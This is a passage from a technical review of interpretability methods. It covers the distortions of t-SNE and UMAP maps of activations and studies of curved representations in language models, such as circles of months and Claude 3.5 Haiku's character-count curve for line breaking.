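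In the plot, the similarity of two points is v_ij = 1/(1 + a|y_i − y_j|²ᵇ), where a and b are constants, and the loss is

Σ [ w_ij log(w_ij/v_ij) + (1 − w_ij) log((1 − w_ij)/(1 − v_ij)) ]

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. De Bodt and colleagues similarly describe both methods as physical systems in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. The main practical difference is UMAP's stronger attraction, which makes its clusters tighter. On their Wikipedia paragraphs, both methods produced clusters matching recognisable topics, such as video games or mathematics. UMAP showed larger and more clearly separated groups, while t-SNE emphasised smaller ones, such as individual countries.

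| Setting | Method | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | t-SNE | The effective number of neighbours per point |
| Number of neighbours, k | UMAP | The number of links per point |
| Minimum distance | UMAP | The constants a and b, and so how tightly points can pack |
| Distance measure | Both | Which points count as close; cosine distance, for example, ignores the length of an activation |
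| Early exaggeration | t-SNE | How strongly neighbours attract during the opening phase |
| Starting positions and random seed | Both | Which local minimum the algorithm reaches |

De Bodt and colleagues recommend trying several neighbourhood sizes and usually leaving the optimiser's settings alone.

### Early maps of networks

In 2019 Shan Carter and colleagues published the Activation Atlas, a map of the activations in an image classifier called InceptionV1. They ran a million photographs through the network, recorded the activation at one random position in each, and used UMAP to place the activations in a plane. They then laid a grid over the plane, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture for each cell that would produce an activation similar to the average. In the resulting grid of pictures, neighbours tend to show related things.

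The most useful findings from the activation atlas came from testing what it appeared to show. For example, the network seemed to associate noodles with woks, and pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan confirmed this by making the classifier more likely to call it a wok. This test would have been just as convincing without the map. The atlas's pictures should be read with more caution, because the average of the activations in a cell can be an activation that no photograph produces.

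Islam, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing hidden patterns in deep neural network feature space continuum*, turned to networks whose outputs are continuous, such as the number of days a patient will survive. They found that t-SNE and UMAP broke the activations of these networks into clusters that had little to do with the output. Their alternative, Manifold Discovery and Analysis (MDA), uses the network's outputs to guide the map. It has four steps:

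1. Measure the distances between the network's outputs for different inputs.
2. Choose an output at one end of the range and sort the others into bins by their distance from it.
3. Find a linear projection of a layer's activations that separates the bins.
4. Train a small network with UMAP's loss to reduce the result to two dimensions.

They colour each point by the correct answer, so a gradual change of colour means that the layer's activations follow the quantity the network is supposed to predict. In a trained network that outlines brain tumours in scans, the colour changed gradually in all four of the layers they examined, for both the training images and new ones. In a network that predicts survival from the activity of 20,531 genes, this pattern was much weaker for new patients. Its predictions also correlated much less with actual survival for new patients (0.35) than for patients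 in the training data (0.93).

It is unclear how much of this order comes from the layer and how much from the method. The code that Islam, Zhou and colleagues released fits the map to the same activations it displays, using bins of the network's outputs for those inputs as a guide. If the outputs are accurate, the bins already follow the correct answers. Their comparison with untrained networks doesn't settle this. An untrained network's outputs are wrong, so a map guided by them would look disordered even if the layer contained useful information. A fairer test would fit the map on some inputs and plot others.

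t-SNE and UMAP also had a disadvantage in this comparison, since they received no information about the outputs. Islam and colleagues argue that such methods suit only classification, and *MicrocrackAttentionNext*, which uses MDA to inspect a network that detects tiny cracks, repeats the claim. But neither t-SNE nor UMAP needs classes. A likelier explanation is that both favour near neighbours over gradual change. De Bodt and colleagues saw the same problem in growing brain tissue, where t-SNE and UMAP highlighted separate clusters of cells and hid the continuous development that Laplacian eigenmaps had recovered.

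### Hidden states of GPT-2 and LLaMA

In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) mapped activations from two older language models. The inputs were passages from books, 128 of 1,024 tokens each for GPT-2 and 64 of 2,048 tokens each for LLaMA-7B. They call the first model GPT-2 Large but describe it as having twelve blocks, the depth of the smallest GPT-2, so its size is uncertain.

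Each block of a transformer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Ning and colleagues recorded what each component adds to the residual stream. In the middle blocks of both models, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs occupied different regions of the PCA and UMAP plots. The PCA result held whether or not the researchers first scaled every vector to the same length.

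Ning and colleagues left the first token of each passage out of their PCA plots because its activations in the middle layers are so much longer than other tokens' that they would dominate the variance. For the UMAP plots they used cosine distance, which ignores length.

They also looked at how activations change with a token's position in the passage, using only PCA because UMAP doesn't preserve geometric shapes. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's starting vector, and earlier work had found that these vectors form a helix. The pattern was still visible in the middle blocks, in every pair of the first six principal components. LLaMA encodes position inside its attention components instead. Its activations at early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud, but only in the first few principal components.

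A reviewer asked whether the UMAP plots were stable, so Ning and colleagues reran UMAP several times, each time fitting the map on 100,000 random activations and then placing 500,000 others in it. Attention and MLP outputs separated in every run. However, in three of the six LLaMA plots they show, a few distant points squeezed everything else into a smaller area, in one case severely. When they fitted on 500,000 activations, this happened nearly every time, and a full day of adjusting the settings didn't fix it.

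They traced some of the distant points in one map back to the text. In one passage, the only such point among 90,068 activations was the MLP output of block 20 for a full stop in a recipe. Another passage had 137, all attention outputs of block 19 for characters of the kind used to draw tables. UMAP put the full stop almost on top of the table characters, although the cosine similarity between the full stop and one of them was only about 0.08. The two were therefore nearly perpendicular in the space UMAP started from, and their closeness in the plot was an artefact.

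These reruns make it unlikely that the split between attention and MLP outputs is an accident of one random seed. But the researchers compared the maps by eye and did not measure how similar they were. PCA had already shown the split, so UMAP served mainly as a second view. The plots also don't explain what the split means, since the researchers already knew which component had produced each vector and coloured the points accordingly.

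### Different data, same map

Comparing runs can't reveal an error that occurs in all of them. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a t-SNE map can look the same whether the clusters in the data are strong or extremely weak.

They measure the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and 0 when there is no separation. They prove that for any clustered dataset and any ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with ε times the silhouette score and exactly the same set of t-SNE maps at every perplexity, where a map is any arrangement at which gradient descent could stop.

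The proof relies on what happens when one adds the same constant to every squared distance. Take the earlier point whose neighbours lie at squared distances of 1 and 4, and add 100 to both. With σ = 1, the affinity of the nearer neighbour becomes

exp(−101/2) / (exp(−101/2) + exp(−104/2)) = 1/(1 + exp(−3/2)) = 0.82

which is the same as before. The factor exp(−100/2) appears in every term and cancels. The entropy is unchanged too, so the chosen perplexity leads to the same σ. But the distances are now √101 and √104, or 10.05 and 10.20, and their ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.015. One neighbour used to be twice as far away as the other, and now they are almost equally far.

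One can always build such a dataset by giving each point its own extra coordinate, equal to √50 for that point and zero for all the others. Any two points then differ by √50 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 100 to their squared distance.

Starting with measurements of 2,638 blood cells, Bergam and colleagues shrank the squared distances between cells and added a constant to each. In the resulting "impostor" dataset, all the cells are nearly equally far apart, yet its t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The order of the distances is the same in both datasets, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours and the impostor still has faint clusters. A reader can use the map to see which cells are most alike, but would be misled by taking its wide gaps as evidence of sharply distinct cell types.

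Activations often resemble the impostor, because the many unrelated differences between texts add a roughly constant amount to every squared distance. t-SNE ignores that constant, which Bergam and colleagues acknowledge may help to filter out noise. How well this works depends on how much the amount varies from pair to pair. In the earlier example of texts with a hundred unrelated differences, the amount was about 100, give or take 14, and t-SNE doesn't remove that variation. If the same total comes from 10,000 differences, each with a variance of 0.01, it varies by only 1.4, and t-SNE is much more likely to reveal a faint cluster.

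Nearly identical datasets can also give completely different maps. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any two maps t-SNE can produce with the same number of points, such as a ring and a pair of clusters, there are two datasets, one for each map, whose corresponding squared distances agree to within any chosen percentage. They again take a dataset for each map, rescale it, and add a constant to the squared distances that is large enough to make all the distances in both datasets almost equal. With 200 points and squared distances that differed by no more than about 1%, they produced a series of strikingly different plots. They chose these small changes deliberately, and the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary measurement error would have the same effect on data with strong clusters.

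Researchers commonly reduce data with PCA before running t-SNE, which means the constant no longer cancels exactly. In tests on 1,000 points from two overlapping clouds in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still produced similar maps from data with very different silhouette scores.

### Added points and outliers

Adding a single point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped distributions in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the map. PCA showed both clusters with or without the added point. The added point had the same effect on t-SNE with 5,000 points.

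The cause is the geometry of high dimensions. If each of the 2,000 coordinates has a variance of one, two points from the same cloud are about √4,000 ≈ 63 apart, but each is only about √2,000 ≈ 45 from the centre of its cloud. As long as the clouds aren't too far apart, the extra point in the middle is therefore the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. t-SNE assigns it affinity that would otherwise go to members of the same cluster, and assigns it more at lower perplexities. At a perplexity of 1, it receives all of the affinity. Bergam and colleagues prove that, at that perplexity, a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 and one with no clusters have identical t-SNE maps once each contains the extra point.

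The map of real text was more robust. It showed 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. Halving the map's silhouette score required adding 220 specially constructed points. Still, plotting the average activation as a reference point among individual activations could accidentally cause a mild version of this problem.

By contrast, t-SNE hides outliers. Each point's affinities to the others add up to one, even if the point is far from all of them, so t-SNE treats its nearest points as real neighbours and pulls it towards them. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large t-SNE map the gap between an outlier and the remaining points can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of those points (or 3.3 units, if they are less than one unit wide). In their experiments the ratio rarely passed 0.2. On 5,050 records of financial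 activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest.

UMAP shares many but not all of these weaknesses. It gave much the same clusters for the blood cells and the impostor, though in different positions. The formula for its weights helps explain why. If a point has neighbours at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest one from each distance, which leaves 0, 1 and 2. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes these values to 0, 0.148 and 0.390. Since σ_i adapts to the scale, only the ratio of the last two values matters, and it rises from 2 to 2.6. UMAP therefore cancels most of the constant's effect, but not all of it.

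In Bergam and colleagues' other tests, UMAP was as unstable as t-SNE when all the distances were nearly equal. A single point in the middle disrupted UMAP less, although several could change the clusters' shapes considerably. UMAP also tended to place outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edges. But in Ning and colleagues' LLaMA maps, UMAP placed a few points far from the rest, so the presence or absence of isolated dots is not good evidence about outliers.

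### Neighbourhoods that don't fit in a plane

Some of these distortions would occur with any algorithm. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask how many dimensions are needed to draw a neighbour graph so that linked points are less than some distance r apart and unlinked points are at least αr apart. If α is 1, the graph can be recovered from the drawing by linking every pair closer than r. A smaller α is less demanding because it allows some unlinked points to be closer together than some linked ones.

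A point with many neighbours shows the difficulty. Suppose one activation has six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. With α = 1, all six must lie less than r from the first point but at least r from one another. In a plane, the lines from the first point to at least two of them would form an angle of 60 degrees or less, putting those two less than r apart, so only five fit. The number of such neighbours that can fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions required grows with the logarithm of the number of neighbours.

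Snoeck and colleagues prove that nearly all graphs with n points need on the order of log n dimensions, even in curved or otherwise unusual spaces and with substantial overlap. Graphs in which every point has the same small number of links typically need at least about log n/log log n. Strong clusters don't remove the problem if linked and unlinked points must be clearly separated (α above 1). So no fixed number of dimensions is enough for all large datasets.

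The result is less decisive for any particular plot. Their general lower bound is

(log n − 2 log 2) / (2 log(8/α))

which is only 1.9 for 10,000 points with α = 1. They also use a definition of dimension that gives the plane a value of three, so this bound excludes the plane only for more than about a million points. For ordinary flat space there is a much stronger bound. They cite a 1989 result that nearly all graphs need at least n/15 dimensions for exact recovery, which is 667 for 10,000 points.

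"Nearly all graphs" also means graphs chosen at random, and the neighbour graph of real activations isn't random. Snoeck and colleagues note that paths, cycles and groups in which everything is linked to everything else need only a few dimensions. If each month is linked to the next, the neighbour graph of the months is a cycle, so it fits in a plane. The barrier matters more for a map of miscellaneous text, where a paragraph about a football club's finances may be close to paragraphs about sport, business and a particular city that aren't close to one another.

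### Reading gaps, sizes and positions

Other theorems support t-SNE. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 2018 that if the data consist of sufficiently well-separated, roughly spherical clusters, t-SNE will show them as clusters, and George Linderman and Stefan Steinerberger proved a similar result. Bergam and colleagues accept these results, but their own theorems concern the reverse inference, from clusters in the map to clusters in the data. The positive results also require demanding conditions. Zhirong Yang and colleagues reported in 2021 that several real datasets with distinct classes don't satisfy them, and that t-SNE failed to separate those classes even after reasonable tuning.

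De Bodt and colleagues defend the maps as a way of finding things nobody thought to look for, such as the clusters of retracted papers that some of them discovered in a map of scientific abstracts. They advise against basing definitive claims on a two-dimensional map or using it for further computation, such as running a clustering algorithm on the plotted positions. They also cite evidence that people prefer plots with well-separated classes, which is another reason for researchers to be careful about choosing the most attractive of several maps.

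A gap between two groups is a reason to check whether they differ, but its width doesn't measure how much. De Bodt and colleagues give an example from genetics, where a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. Researchers can check a gap between activations by calculating silhouette scores from the original vectors, or by training a classifier to separate the groups and testing it on new texts. The texts should be new because the map may have split a continuous cloud at an arbitrary place, and a classifier can learn to reproduce that split. The lack of a gap is also weak evidence, because adding one point to the data can remove a gap.

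The size of a cluster in a t-SNE map is a poor guide to how varied its members are. Suppose two distant groups have the same number of points and the same shape, but one is ten times as wide. At a perplexity well below the size of the groups, σ_i will be ten times as large in the wide group, so the affinities within the two groups are the same and do not lead t-SNE to draw them at different sizes. Measuring variance or average distances directly is a better way to compare how varied two groups of activations are.

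Positions in the map are reliable only over short distances, and not always then, as the full stop and the table characters in LLaMA show. This can be measured by the fraction of each point's ten nearest neighbours that are still among its ten nearest in the map. By this measure, t-SNE did best of the six methods that de Bodt and colleagues compared on four datasets. PCA was better at preserving distances across the whole map, as was metric MDS, which arranges the points so that all their distances match the original ones as closely as possible. The placement of clusters relative to one another may be meaningless, and the horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning because rotating the map doesn't change the loss.

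A t-SNE map of activations for the months might show twelve separate clusters, with March next to October. This wouldn't be evidence against a circle in the original activations, and even clusters in calendar order wouldn't establish one. Checking for a circle would require comparing the distances between months in the original activations.

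## Curved representations found in language models

Engels and colleagues found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles inside real language models, and they did so without a two-dimensional map. They began with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If a layer encodes the month on a circle, an SAE could describe the circle's plane with a few latents, but several would have to be active at once for almost every month, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. Training therefore tends to produce many latents that point at different parts of the circle. Neighbouring latents have similar directions, which gives a way to find them:

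1. Group the latents whose directions have a high cosine similarity.
2. For each group, rebuild the activations from that group's latents alone, skipping any activation for which none of them is active.
3. Run PCA on the rebuilt activations and look for a shape.

In layer 7 of GPT-2, one group of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features arranges the days of the week in order around a circle, another arranges the months, and a third arranges the years of the twentieth century. SAE features for Mistral 7B also form circles of days and months. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the group is active, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

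The method needed no calendar, but people still had to recognise the circles among 1,000 groups. To narrow the search, Engels and colleagues turned their definition of an irreducible feature into two scores. The separability index measures how strongly a feature's two coordinates depend on each other:

S = min I(a; b)

where a and b are the two coordinates after a rotation, I is their mutual information (how many bits knowing one reveals about the other), and the minimum is over all rotations. Despite its name, a high value means that the feature is hard to separate. For twelve months evenly spaced on a circle, the best rotation gives each coordinate six possible values. Knowing one coordinate narrows the other from six values to two, so S is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

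The mixture index is the largest share of points, over all choices of the vector v and the constant c, that lie in a narrow band |v·f + c| < ε√(E[(v·f + c)²]), where f is a point, E is the average over all points and ε is 0.1. If a feature consists of parts that never occur together, one part is constant whenever the other is active, so a band around that constant contains many points. A low index is therefore evidence against such a mixture.

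When the researchers ranked the GPT-2 groups by a combination of the two scores, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the scores dropped the months to 105th. They found few other groups they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether the models have few such features, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering missed them.

### Calendar arithmetic

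A circle is a convenient shape for calendar arithmetic, because adding four months is a rotation by 120 degrees. To test whether models use circles this way, Engels and colleagues wrote 144 prompts such as "Four months from January is" and 49 similar ones about days of the week. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the month prompts and 29 of the day prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 got 10 and 8, about as many as guessing would give. GPT-2 also has the circles, so a model can arrange the months in a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

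For the two models that could do the task, the researchers tried to change the answer by moving the starting day or month around its circle. They reduced the activation h of the day's token to its top five principal components, Wh, and fitted a linear map P so that

P W h ≈ (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α is the number of the day. They then replaced the activation with the average over all prompts, shifted so that P gives the position of a different day. This removes everything else that distinguished the activation from the average, so if the answer changes to match, two numbers are enough to convey the day. In early layers the replacement had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

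By itself, a good fit to a circle is weak evidence of a circular representation. Seven points at equal distances from one another have no order, but because they span six dimensions, a linear map can place them at the corners of a heptagon in any order. A linear map from five dimensions can still come close.

Two other results make the circle more credible. In many layers, the circle appears in the top two principal components of the activations, without any fitted map. The intervention also worked in the plane the SAE identified. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, intervening in that plane left the original answer's score 2.01 below the new answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for the map fitted to the task. When the researchers reused the same plane and map at layer 6, the gap was 2.32 with the SAE's plane, while the fitted map left the two answers' scores level.

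They also tried points off the circle, from its centre out to twice its radius, and concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. The days otherwise form seven separate clusters, so they checked for positions in between. In texts about "very early" or "very late" on a given day, Mistral's activations shifted towards the previous or next day.

### Features as metric spaces

Modell and colleagues offer a theory of how a curve's shape relates to the concept it represents. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between each pair. A concept that is simply present or absent has one value. The years of a century form an interval, and the dates of the year form a circle on which 31 December is one day from 1 January.

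The continuous correspondence hypothesis holds that a continuous function φ maps each value z of a concept to a different unit vector φ(z). If the set of values is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), the vectors have the same topology as the concept. For example, an interval becomes a curve that doesn't cross itself, and a circle becomes a closed loop.

This hypothesis predicts almost nothing about a finite list of values, because any placement of the twelve months at twelve different points is continuous, even in a random order. It makes a meaningful prediction only for values that vary continuously, such as hues or times of day.

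A second hypothesis is that if two values are a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors is g(d²), where g is a smooth function with g′(0) < 0. The theorem then implies that the length of any path in activation space equals the length of the corresponding path in the concept times √(−2g′(0)).

The proof starts from the distance between two unit vectors:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

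A vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so g(0) = 1. Substituting g(d²) for the cosine gives

‖u − v‖² = 2(g(0) − g(d²)) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

when d is small. A short step of length d in the concept is therefore a step of about √(−2g′(0))·d between activations. If one divides a path of length L into n equal steps, the error in each step is at most a constant times (L/n)². The n errors together come to at most a constant times L²/n, which vanishes as the steps get shorter.

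The four-dimensional curve of months from earlier, (cos t, sin t, cos 3t, sin 3t)/√2, consists of unit vectors, so the theorem applies to it. Two points whose angles differ by d have a cosine similarity of

(cos d + cos 3d)/2 ≈ 1 − (1 + 9)d²/4 = 1 − 2.5d²

so g′(0) is −2.5 and the factor is √5, or about 2.24. The year has a length of 2π in angle, which makes the loop 14.05 long. The twelve straight links between neighbouring months add up to only 12.78, because each one cuts across a bend. With 365 daily links the total would be correct to two decimal places.

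The same example shows why the second hypothesis covers only nearby values. The similarity is 0.43 for months one apart, −0.25 for months two apart and 0.25 for months four apart, even though distance along the loop is exactly proportional to time.

### Colours, dates and years

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three concepts. For colours and dates, they used an OpenAI model that turns a text into a unit vector of 3,072 numbers, and kept the first few principal components. For the years of the twentieth century, they used activations that Engels and colleagues had reconstructed from GPT-2's year latents. In three dimensions, the colours form a loop in colour-wheel order, the dates form another loop, and the years form an open curve that bends repeatedly. Mistral's days and months also bend through a third dimension, which the usual two-dimensional plots don't show.

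To check the order of the years, the researchers built a graph that linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, the smallest number that kept the graph connected. They then ranked the activations by the length of the shortest path from the average activation for 1900, using the same path lengths that Isomap computes. The ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.97 with the true years, so about 98.5% of pairs were in the right order (ignoring ties). The researchers used dates to choose the starting point and select the activations, but they built the graph only from distances between activations.

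If the distance between two years is the number of years between them, the theorem predicts path lengths proportional to that number, but recent years were too far apart to fit this prediction. Modell and colleagues then measured each year by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2, and the correlation between predicted and measured lengths was 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. For dates, the correlation was 0.97 using ordinary calendar distance. The evidence for colours was weak.

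Choosing a new distance after the first one failed makes the result for years less convincing. On any curve that doesn't cross itself, defining the distance between two years as the length of curve between them would make the theorem hold automatically. The logarithm is less arbitrary, because its only constant comes from the release date. Applying the same rule to models released in other years would be a better test.

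The results for colours and dates also depend on discarding most of the text vector. Modell and colleagues found that distances match a simple concept only after this step, but the discarded components often had clear structure too. They suspect that the model's similarities reflect much more than hue or the calendar. If so, the simple distance describes only a chosen projection of the representation.

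They add that researchers often have to remove false shortcuts from the neighbour graph by hand. A high correlation over all pairs also doesn't establish that a single function g holds everywhere on the curve. None of these tests changes an activation, so they don't show whether GPT-2 uses the positions of the years.

### Word statistics and the shape of the calendar

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such curves to how often words appear near each other. Their theory covers word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a single fixed vector. These models approximately factorise the matrix

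M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear close together, and P_i and P_j are their overall probabilities. An entry is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance would predict. The coordinates of the word vectors are the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the twelve-by-twelve table for the months is then the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves, so the month at angle t has the coordinates

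(a₁cos t, a₁sin t, a₂cos 2t, a₂sin 2t, a₃cos 3t, …)

apart from an overall scale. The first pair is a circle, and the later pairs add ripples.

In Wikipedia, the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them, which makes the slowest waves the largest. For instance, if the association shrank by a factor of e every three months, the second pair of waves would have about a third of the variance of the first, and the third pair about a sixth. This explains why a plot of two components shows a clean circle and a third component reveals bends. The four-dimensional example is less realistic because it would require texts in which January appears with May more often than with March. Years don't wrap around as months do, so the theory predicts that they form an open curve made of similar waves.

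Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with vectors trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Both matched well, and the exceptions had recognisable causes. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss. The word "May" is out of place in the Wikipedia vectors because it is also a verb, but not in Gemma, where the rest of the prompt makes the meaning clear. Gemma also processes years one digit at a time, so years that share digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations regardless of how far apart they are in time.

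To remove the direct evidence for the calendar, they then set every entry of M between two months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. With 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The circle remained because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

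Word-embedding models arrange the months in a circle even though they have no later layers that could use it. The statistics of text can therefore be expected to produce such circles, and finding one in a language model isn't evidence that the model has a method for calendar arithmetic. GPT-2's failure at calendar arithmetic is consistent with this. However, the proofs that text statistics produce circles apply only to word embeddings. For language models, the support is the observed match between their representations and the predicted ones.

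A linear probe can read the year from a curve that winds through several dimensions, because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. An accurate linear probe therefore doesn't imply that the values lie along a line. Karkada and colleagues prove that for a concept with one coordinate, the probe's squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r, where r is the number of principal components it uses.

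### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) traces a curved representation from the components that build it to the output it affects. The study examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and this word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline. "Tin" would fit, bringing the line to only 46. The task is difficult because the model receives tokens, which don't come with character counts.

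The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for a representation of the number of characters since the last newline. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted this count, explaining 98.5% of the variance. As with the years, the probe's accuracy didn't show that the counts lay on a line.

The first clue came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set of features for several layers. Ten of its 10 million features responded to the character count. One was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened further along the line. For most counts, two features were active at once.

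They then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and in those six dimensions the averages formed a smooth, twisting curve. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The ten features therefore divide the curve into overlapping stretches, and their relative strengths give the position within a stretch. Crosscoders of other sizes divided the curve in much the same way, although some features also depended on the width of the line.

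The PCA shows that the averages change smoothly with the count and occupy about six dimensions, when 150 points could occupy up to 149. The averages would form a one-dimensional family in any case, because averaging by a known count always gives one point per count. Individual activations are noisier than the averages, and probes trained to predict the exact count had a typical error of five characters.

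Gurnee and colleagues argue that such a curve is a good compromise. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or need vectors of very different lengths. A separate direction for each count would use too many dimensions. Along the curve, similarity falls below zero as two counts move apart and then rises again, much as it does from January to March to May in the four-dimensional example. The researchers call this ringing and explain it as Karkada and colleagues explain the ripples: it results from keeping slow waves and dropping fast ones. Slow waves alone account for at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components.

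### Attention heads that rotate the curve

The model computes how much room is left on the line by comparing the current count i with the line width k, which it represents at earlier newline tokens. Attention heads, the separate units of an attention component, make this comparison. A head applies one linear map to the current token's activation and another to each earlier token's activation. The dot product of the two results is the earlier token's score, and the head copies more information from tokens with higher scores.

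A flat circle is enough to show how this can work. Let the count i sit at angle iω and the width k at angle kω. A head that rotates the count by a further sω produces the score

cos((k − i − s)ω)

which is highest when exactly s characters are left, whatever the line width. If the model stored both numbers on a line, the score would be a multiple of i·k. This grows steadily with either number and has no peak where the line is about to end.

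Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something very similar with the real curves. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and for widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads applies its maps, the highest similarity is close to 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

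One head can't distinguish all the values, since its output is nearly the same for 5 remaining characters as for 17. The model uses about three of these heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and their outputs add up to a curve on which all the values are distinct.

The network's late layers use nearly perpendicular subspaces to represent the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

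Attention heads also build the counting curve. Five heads in the first layer each contribute a nearly straight line, and the sum of their outputs is curved. Together they explain 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads from the first two layers explain 97%.

The researchers tested this account with several interventions. They first deleted the subspace that represents the character count at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise. A subspace can also contain other features, but they think this is unlikely to matter here because the count is active on nearly every token.

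In a finer test they edited the count in the aluminum example. If μ₄₂ is the average activation for 42 characters and μ_c the average for some other count c, the new activation is

h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this change at three early layers for the last token, and made a corresponding change for the token before it. Changing only the six-dimensional part altered whether the model predicted a newline. Editing the number of characters remaining had a similar effect.

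The last test checked a prediction about inputs. The string "@@" appears in records of changes to computer code, where it can mark a new place to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to it. In the original aluminum example, the model predicted a newline with probability 0.79. Inserting "@@" without changing the length of the line disrupted that prediction. Of 180 two-character strings, most lowered the probability only moderately, and the few that lowered it a lot came mostly from code. Strings with larger effects tended to receive more attention from the counting heads.

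These edits are good evidence that the model uses the count, but weaker evidence about the curve, because each edit jumps from one average to another and would also work if the 150 averages were unconnected points. Whether it matters to follow the curve between them is a question for later steering experiments. The best evidence that the shape matters is that the heads' weights perform a rotation, which needs at least two dimensions. The study leaves some steps unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. Outsiders can't repeat the study on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights aren't public, so they have to look for the curve in open models.

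### Manifold learning or PCA with labels

Very little of this work used a manifold-learning algorithm.

| Study | Finding | How the researchers found it | Use of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Circles of days, months and years | Clustering of SAE latents, then PCA | To recognise the circles afterwards |
| Engels and colleagues | Changed answers to calendar questions | Linear map from five principal components | To fit the map |
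| Modell and colleagues | Order of the years in GPT-2 | Shortest paths in a neighbour graph | To select the activations and the starting year |
| Modell and colleagues | Spacing of dates and colours | PCA, then shortest paths | To choose the texts and the distance to compare with |
| Karkada and colleagues | Waves in the vectors for months and years | PCA | To choose the words |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Curve of character counts | PCA on averages | To compute an average for each count |

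Only the two analyses that computed shortest paths used a method from that family, and both stopped before Isomap's final step, which turns path lengths into coordinates.

The hard part of using PCA with labels can be finding the right quantity to label. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress on understanding line breaking when they first tried probes and interventions alone. They didn't yet know that the model represents the character count and the line width separately, or that the width appears only at newlines. They identified the right quantities using the crosscoder's features, and they call for methods that detect manifolds without supervision. Modell and colleagues likewise say that proposing a distance by hand for each concept won't scale, especially for concepts with no obvious candidate, such as emotions.

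## How sparse autoencoders represent a curved manifold

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features without labels, so they are a natural way to look for curves that nobody has thought of. But each latent can only add a multiple of one fixed direction, so an SAE has to combine several latents to represent a curve.

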